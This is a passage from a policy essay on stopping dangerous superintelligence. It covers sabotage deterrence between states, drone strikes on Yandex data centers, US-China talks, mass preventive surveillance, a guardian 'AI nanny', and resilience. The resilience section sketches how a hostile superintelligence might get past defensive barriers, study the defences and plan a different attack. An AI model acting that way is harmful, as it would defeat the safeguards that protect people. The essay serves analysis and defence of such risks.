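They think states probably would not need missiles to sabotage a rival's AI project, because AI companies' security is poor and training is unpredictable enough that sabotage can look like bad luck. They recommend building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and advise against burying them. Burying a large data center could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers could still reach it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability to each other in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defenses.

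Under MAIM, a state would strike a rival's AI project before it was finished, to make it fail, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack that has already happened. This is mostly deterrence by denial, although threats against targets unrelated to AI would be punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that sabotage could deter a rival even if nobody could tell who was responsible. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. But the strikes on Iraq and Iran may have made both governments want the bomb more, so the comparison isn't very encouraging.

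For the threat to work, rivals would have to see each other's progress, agree roughly on what would provoke an attack, act in time, do lasting damage and convince each other that they meant it.

### Could rivals see enough?

The biggest data centers are hard to hide, but rivals can learn little from them about how close a project is to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that better algorithms can matter as much as more chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 that its models took less computing than outsiders had thought supports his point.

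A government could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence, or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage the project. False alarms could be common even if spies were usually right. Suppose that 5 out of 100 large projects are real bids, and that intelligence agencies identify 90% of those but wrongly suspect 10% of the others. They would suspect about 14 projects, and only about a third of those would be real bids.

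Inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, calls this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can detect the crossing, and it may need inspections to do that. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That danger is a good reason to want inspections, but it doesn't show that governments could tell when to attack.

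### Where is the line, and is there time to act?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because no single step would justify an attack, even if the steps together led to superintelligence. Abecassis adds that companies cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can extend its abilities after training. A model built for programming may also turn out to be good at AI research.

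Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully automated research, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation. They don't think the line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that a vague threat deters, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A blackout is also sudden, whereas companies hand over research to AI gradually. Amodei says AI is already helping to build its successors, but no government is known to have attacked a data center because of it.

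If states wait until AI research is fully automated before acting, they may have little time left. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections range from months to years, and that governments could draw the line earlier if a recursion proved too fast. Abecassis also wants an earlier line, based on advanced chip manufacturing or the number of chips in one place, because rivals could monitor these more easily. Countries would then wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

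### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

If engineers discover sabotage to a model during training, they can go back to an earlier copy. Attacks on hardware may miss most of it. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Abecassis has also taken part in exercises in which players act out an AI crisis. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but he has yet to see sabotage halt AI development. He admits the sample is small.

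Repeated sabotage could, however, delay a project indefinitely. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work, and a rival sabotages it every six months. If each attack destroys three months' work, the project takes 42 months. If each destroys five months' work, it takes nine and a half years, and if each destroys six, it never finishes. But sabotage at one site wouldn't stop researchers elsewhere from finding better methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, therefore think that deterrence might slow AI progress for a while but probably wouldn't halt it permanently.

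A state might even attempt a project it expected to lose to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, who argue that halting AI development has "essentially the same costs" as losing it to sabotage. If so, a state risks nothing by going ahead. But a state would save money by not starting, and if it gave up only superintelligence, it could keep its ordinary AI services, which an attack might destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research.

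### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones attacked data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The first strike, on the night of October 7, started a fire at a site in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. The site reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI. Within a week, drones had hit three of the company's six data centers and forced two to shut down completely, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. The attacks disrupted payments, deliveries and many websites.

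Specialists at first expected the damage to last. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that soot had probably reached all three supercomputers and that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. On October 26, however, Yandex said the machines were unharmed and it had moved them to new sites, where they would continue to train language models (Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026)). The supercomputers were still offline that day, more than two weeks after the first strike, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

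Yandex has an obvious reason to play down the damage. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that in November the company admitted it could not recover 2.84% of its cloud customers' data. Yandex also opened new cloud facilities at secret locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

Ukraine's strikes on Yandex show that drones can shut down large data centers in a nuclear-armed country without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine was not trying to stop a superintelligence. Kyiv called the strikes retaliation for Russian attacks on similar targets (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*), and Russia is years behind the United States and China in AI. Ukraine and Russia were also already at war, so Russia's restraint is a poor guide to how the United States would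 respond to a Chinese missile in peacetime. If Yandex is telling the truth, its most important chips survived and were moved within three weeks to new locations, which an attacker would have to find.

### Would either side carry out the threat?

Chinese leaders might fear American retaliation for sabotage more than they fear the American AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Most governments also regard training an AI as normal business and would consider it an outrage to bomb a data center.

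Whether a threat of sabotage is believable depends on how dangerous leaders think the rival project is. Suppose Chinese leaders think that an American project has a 20% chance of ending China's independence, that an attack would halve this chance, and that a major war would be equally bad. They should attack only if the chance of starting such a war is below 10%. If they put the danger from the project at 80%, they should accept up to a 40% chance of war. The threat therefore becomes more believable as superintelligence gets closer, but by then there may be little time to act on it.

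Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what is at stake. They also think small early attacks could show that a state was serious. They reject the RAND researchers' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor.

A credible threat of sabotage could also be dangerous. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects an attack and so wants to strike first. A country that was far behind might be especially tempted to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

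Better security could make the standoff less stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if companies learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, a rival state could threaten them only with missiles. Yet Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want companies to protect their models from terrorists. It would be hard to stop terrorists from stealing a model while leaving the project open to sabotage by foreign governments.

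### Negotiating instead

The United States and China could also agree to hold back. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. China raised AI again when Xi met Trump in October 2025, but CNAS (2026) reported the following May that no further discussions had taken place.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel might keep a false alarm from leading to an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

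Some American policymakers think limits should wait until the United States is further ahead. As Mahmood (2026) explains in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, they reason that past treaties between two powers worked because the two were roughly equal, or because the weaker one decided it could not win and accepted a poor deal to avoid a worse one. The American and Russian treaties on nuclear warheads, for instance, set the same limits for both sides. These policymakers therefore want to tighten export controls to extend the American lead, perhaps to two years, before they negotiate.

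The history doesn't fit this argument perfectly. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so a shared scare seems to have mattered more than equal arsenals. But these agreements did not cap either side's weapons, so they are a better precedent for an AI incident channel than for a halt to superintelligence. China has never been through a comparable crisis, which CFR considers one reason China is skeptical of arms control.

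Trying to extend the American lead could also backfire. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, a larger lead would give China more reason to sabotage American projects before it fell further behind.

NIPP (2026), a defense think tank in Virginia, doubts that arms control suits AI. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon that inspectors can count, and that China would gain from a slowdown because it is behind. However, inspectors could count chips, and the United States and China could begin with a narrower agreement. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests extending the principle of human control over nuclear weapons to AI-related biological threats.

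Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in either country's interest, even if each country cares only about itself. Supporters of a race see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this overstates the value of racing, because a race makes war and loss of control more likely and the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. The table compares the two views, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

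| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Value to supporters of a race | Value to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 1 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 |

Even with the revised numbers, a country loses nothing by racing and gains something if its rival races too. The case for restraint therefore depends on the claim that racing provokes the rival to race. If the rival is certain to race when the country does, racing is worth 1, and holding back is worth 3 times the chance that the rival also holds back. Restraint is better if that chance is above one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against giving the exact numbers much weight, but the example shows why each government's guess about what the other will do matters so much.

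In 2025 they could argue that no such race had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI. That argument is harder to make now that Trump speaks of superintelligence as something to win. A country might still risk holding back if it knew it could disable a rival project that broke an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise see sabotage as a way to enforce agreements, and doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some means of stopping violations.

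### Which builders would hold back?

The threat of sabotage should work best on governments, which have populations to protect and data centers that a rival can find. It could also work on companies. Even an executive who believes superintelligence is safe doesn't want to lose a data center worth billions of dollars, and a successionist employee would lose access to its computers. But a company's own government might promise to defend it, and a foreign rival would then have to decide whether stopping the company was worth a war.

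Small groups are much harder to threaten, because a state may not know where they are or even that they exist. Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on deterring terrorists, whose behavior they consider less predictable, and would instead deny them chips and models. A group that wanted a global war might even welcome the standoff between the great powers and try to start a war by faking evidence that one of them was close to superintelligence.

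States and companies may become harder to deter as well. If the computing needed for a dangerous system keeps falling, they will be able to move their projects from huge data centers to buildings that a rival can't identify.

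## What would stop those whom nothing deters, and at what cost?

If the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous system keeps falling, a group that fears neither prison nor failure may one day be able to build one in an ordinary office. The remaining answers would be that police could find the builders before they finished, a protective AI built earlier could stop them, or people could delay the danger until they had prepared defenses. All three accept that some people cannot be persuaded or frightened, but dispute other premises of the original claim.

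| Answer | Premise it disputes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive policing | Such people will get the means | Close watch on everyone who could build the system, in every country |
| A protective AI | Such people will get the means | A superhuman AI that reliably does what its makers intended |
| Resilience | One success is enough | Defenses that work against an opponent cleverer than their designers |
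| Delay | Such people will get the means, at least before anyone is ready | Cooperation between rivals, and good use of the time |

### Catching the builder before the act

The threat of arrest after a catastrophe does not deter someone who hopes to die in it. Bostrom therefore argues that police would have to intercept members of the apocalyptic residual while they were still preparing. He calls this preventive policing, and he means it for acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city.

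Bostrom illustrates the most intensive version with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a tag around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones, which Bostrom gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI software analyzes the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Encrypting messages would not protect a plotter, because the cameras would also record the screen. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors check the officers for abuse.

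He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people that is about $1.1 trillion, some of which governments would recover through lower crime. The price is plausible. If software examined one picture every ten seconds, at a hundredth of a cent each, watching one person would cost about $315 a year. The price of AI would have to fall by only a little more than half to bring that below $140, though networks and officers would cost extra. Governments would also have a starting point, since, as *I want the deal that the US government got* points out, businesses already collect large amounts of data on individuals.

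Preventing a superintelligence might require much less surveillance than preventing a weapon anyone could make in a kitchen. Bostrom mentions a partial version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the surveillance tags. If 50,000 people had the skills to advance frontier AI, watching them all would cost $7 million a year, at $140 per person. Combined with monitoring of large chip clusters, this might catch a radicalized engineer whom export rules wouldn't affect. But the list would have to grow as AI took over the engineers' work, and eventually it might include anyone with enough computers.

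Such a system would also have to be extremely accurate. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be 8,000 plotters. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police would need about a 99.999% chance of catching each one. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million of them, or 1,000 for every plotter. With only eight plotters, a 98.7% chance of catching each one would be enough, but there would be a million false alarms per plotter. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but a superintelligence might not give any such warning.

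Governments could not wait until they needed a surveillance system to start building it, because a reliable one would take years. Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but he admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler could use to take total control. Every country would also have to take part, since a single one that refused could shelter the builders. Policing also does little about governments themselves, because a state that wanted a superintelligence would exempt its own project.

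### The risk of a lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks efforts to prevent catastrophes could cause a worse one. In a 2008 Econlib post, he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday would become the excuse for creating one.

Past totalitarian governments did not last long. Hitler's fell in less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In an earlier post for Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that this is because a totalitarian regime survives only if each leader's successor is also a believer. Rulers who shut out foreign influence fall behind their rivals, but those who let it in expose their future successors to other ideas. Technology that solves the problem of succession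 could free rulers from this dilemma, and so could a world government, which would have no rivals.

Under a worldwide panopticon, the police could watch every candidate for high office from childhood, and people would have no freer country to compare their own with or move to. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet".

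Caplan says his 5% is a guess, and he has never lost sleep over the risk. *Stable totalitarianism* notes that no totalitarian state has come close to the dominance it would need, though it says AI and better surveillance might soon change this. But even a small risk matters, because the benefit of the panopticon may be small too. Suppose people whom only preventive policing could stop create a 1% chance of catastrophe this century. Anyone who thought catastrophe and permanent tyranny equally terrible should reject a system that removed this danger but added a 2% chance of permanent tyranny.

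Constant surveillance would do harm even under a decent government. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes systems that could detect someone littering or jaywalking, fine them on the spot and record the offense permanently, and it predicts "profound chilling effects" on personal freedom. Perfect enforcement could also make bad laws harder to change. In many countries, gay couples lived together illegally for decades, and the laws against them ended partly because their neighbors came to know them.

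Bostrom acknowledges most of these dangers and does not say that the world should build the system. He suggests that designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use and hide any information an investigator did not need. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a cruder one built in a panic. This is a reasonable argument for planning safeguards early, but a much weaker one for building the cameras, because a future government could remove the safeguards and keep the cameras.

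### Studying the people and the technology

Surveillance might create more of the people it was meant to stop. Ćirković thinks totalitarian rule turns some people against humanity, and he describes a vicious circle in which heavier policing radicalizes more people, which then seems to justify still heavier policing. He would rather find out what makes people want to destroy civilization and use that knowledge to keep others from wanting the same. This is the only proposal here that addresses the claim's first premise, that such people exist. It wouldn't reduce their number to zero, but Ćirković argues that having fewer of them would give us more time, and that some destructive projects need a minimum number of participants.

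Ćirković also proposes mapping which inventions lead to which others, so that governments could steer research away from the worst ones. He compares the mapmaker to a good car mechanic, who can tell which parts are likely to fail without memorizing every part. Such a map would help little against superintelligence, because researchers already know that it is dangerous but don't know which methods will produce it. A detailed map might also help people who want to build dangerous technologies. Ćirković's measures restrict freedom little, so they are worth trying first, but he accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

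### A protective AI built first

Yampolskiy notes that some writers would rely on a benevolent superintelligence to keep anyone from building a malevolent one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a more modest guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge force of robots. Its makers would program it to block dangerous technologies, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and leave its own goals unchanged. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which he hoped people would by then know how to build safely.

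Goertzel reasoned that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that human officials will be less and less able to keep up. A guardian AI of limited intelligence should also be easier to build than a safe AI that keeps improving itself. Unlike the police, it could stop governments as well as cults.

The main objection is that the guardian would have to be safe before anyone gave it so much power. *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's view that building a safe guardian would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully "friendly" superintelligence. This is the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Goertzel admitted that nobody could specify the guardian's goals precisely. He wanted it to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood them,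 but conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

He expected the problem to be manageable in systems with an explicit list of goals, and more serious in systems whose designers barely understood how they worked. Today's leading models are closer to the second kind, because developers train them on examples instead of writing their goals into the program. Hubinger described Anthropic as having no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. A company in that position can't promise a guardian that would protect people without becoming what Yampolskiy calls an overly "strict parent".

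Power is a further difficulty. Goertzel conceded that installing the guardian would take either close cooperation among the strongest governments or one party acting alone. Chinese leaders would see an American guardian imposed on China as the kind of bid for domination that might provoke them to sabotage it. The guardian would also solve Caplan's problem of succession, because software doesn't grow old. Goertzel meant the guardian to be temporary, but *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a version that would hold back superintelligence forever.

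A guardian is useful only if it comes first, so every developer who trusts its own intentions has a reason to hurry. Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of building a safe guardian if it takes five years, but only a 50% chance if it rushes and finishes in two, and that each year there is a 5% chance that a malicious builder gets there first. The careful plan then succeeds 62% of the time and the rushed one 45%. Rushing is better only if the malicious builder's yearly chance is above roughly 15%. No known doomsday cult has anything near that chance, so the pressure to rush would come mostly from rival companies and states, which other measures might restrain.

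Yampolskiy expects the plan to fail because the malevolent system may come first or the benevolent one may prove too limited. He adds that a war between AI systems could itself be extremely dangerous for the people caught in it.

### Defenses that limit the damage

Resilience means limiting the harm a hostile system can do once it exists. An AI system in a data center has to act through something outside it, such as hacked machinery, money, human helpers or an engineered germ. Engineers can repair the software that runs power stations, hospitals can keep equipment that works without a network, and laboratories can refuse to make dangerous DNA for strangers. In a 2007 talk published by IEET, a technology think tank, Hughes proposed extending the networks that respond to computer viruses so that they could detect and counter hostile machine minds.

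Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on making models safe or keeping them from bad actors. They also expect the speed of human and organizational change, more than AI's abilities, to determine how fast it transforms society. A government that accepted their argument could start building resilience at once, without having to identify the apocalyptic residual, read anyone's messages or reach an agreement with China. The improvements would be useful against ordinary criminals even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

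Many people in the AI industry, and some of its strongest critics, hold the opposite view, that a superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor offered an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues have since answered such predictions partly with evidence about current systems. When they had advanced AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This gives good reason to doubt that today's agents can do such research unaided, but a superintelligence would by definition be far better at it. Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience is therefore strongest for the systems that come before the superintelligence in the original claim.

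The chance of stopping a hostile system depends heavily on its ability. Suppose it has to get past five independent barriers. With a 50% chance at each, it gets past all five about 3% of the time, but with a 95% chance at each, it succeeds 77% of the time. A superintelligence might also find a route that bypasses all five. One commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* notes that very good vaccines or protective equipment could deal with an engineered germ without mass surveillance. But a superintelligence, unlike a germ, could study the defences against it and plan a different attack.

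Defenders would have better odds if they had a superintelligence too. A small group would probably finish its system years after the leading developers, and by then the defenders' AI might be far more capable than the attackers'. That lead would make a single malicious success survivable, but only if the leading developers had kept control of their own systems. Even then, attackers may have an advantage, because releasing a germ is easier than protecting 8 billion people from it, however clever both sides are.

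### Building the defenses first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would speed up work on disease monitoring and better air filters, and avoid work on easier ways of enriching uranium. For AI, a government might pay for secure software, chips that inspectors can monitor, and research on controlling advanced systems, while limiting the largest training runs.

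The principle can help even if someone will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order still matters. Suppose a dangerous system arrives two years before the defense against it, and each year in between carries a 10% risk of disaster. The total risk is 19%, and cutting the gap to six months reduces it to about 5%. Bostrom uses similar reasoning against researchers who say that somebody else will make a dangerous discovery if they don't. Their work would be a waste of money if it didn't bring the discovery forward at all, and if it does, even a month may matter.

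He also says the main limitation is that better timing does not solve the problem if protection is much harder to invent than destruction, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances. In AI, protective research is also hard to tell from dangerous research. For example, training models to follow human instructions began partly as safety research, and it helped turn them into popular products that paid for larger models.

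Delay would give the defenders more time, but it counts against the third premise only while it lasts. Bess (2020) writes in *Plan B for Strong AI* that continually postponing such machines until they were safe would be a welcome achievement for humanity, but that the historical record suggests "we shouldn't bank on it". The value of any delay depends on what people do with it. Anthropic's current delay is due to last at least six weeks, while replacing insecure equipment in power stations and hospitals can take many years.
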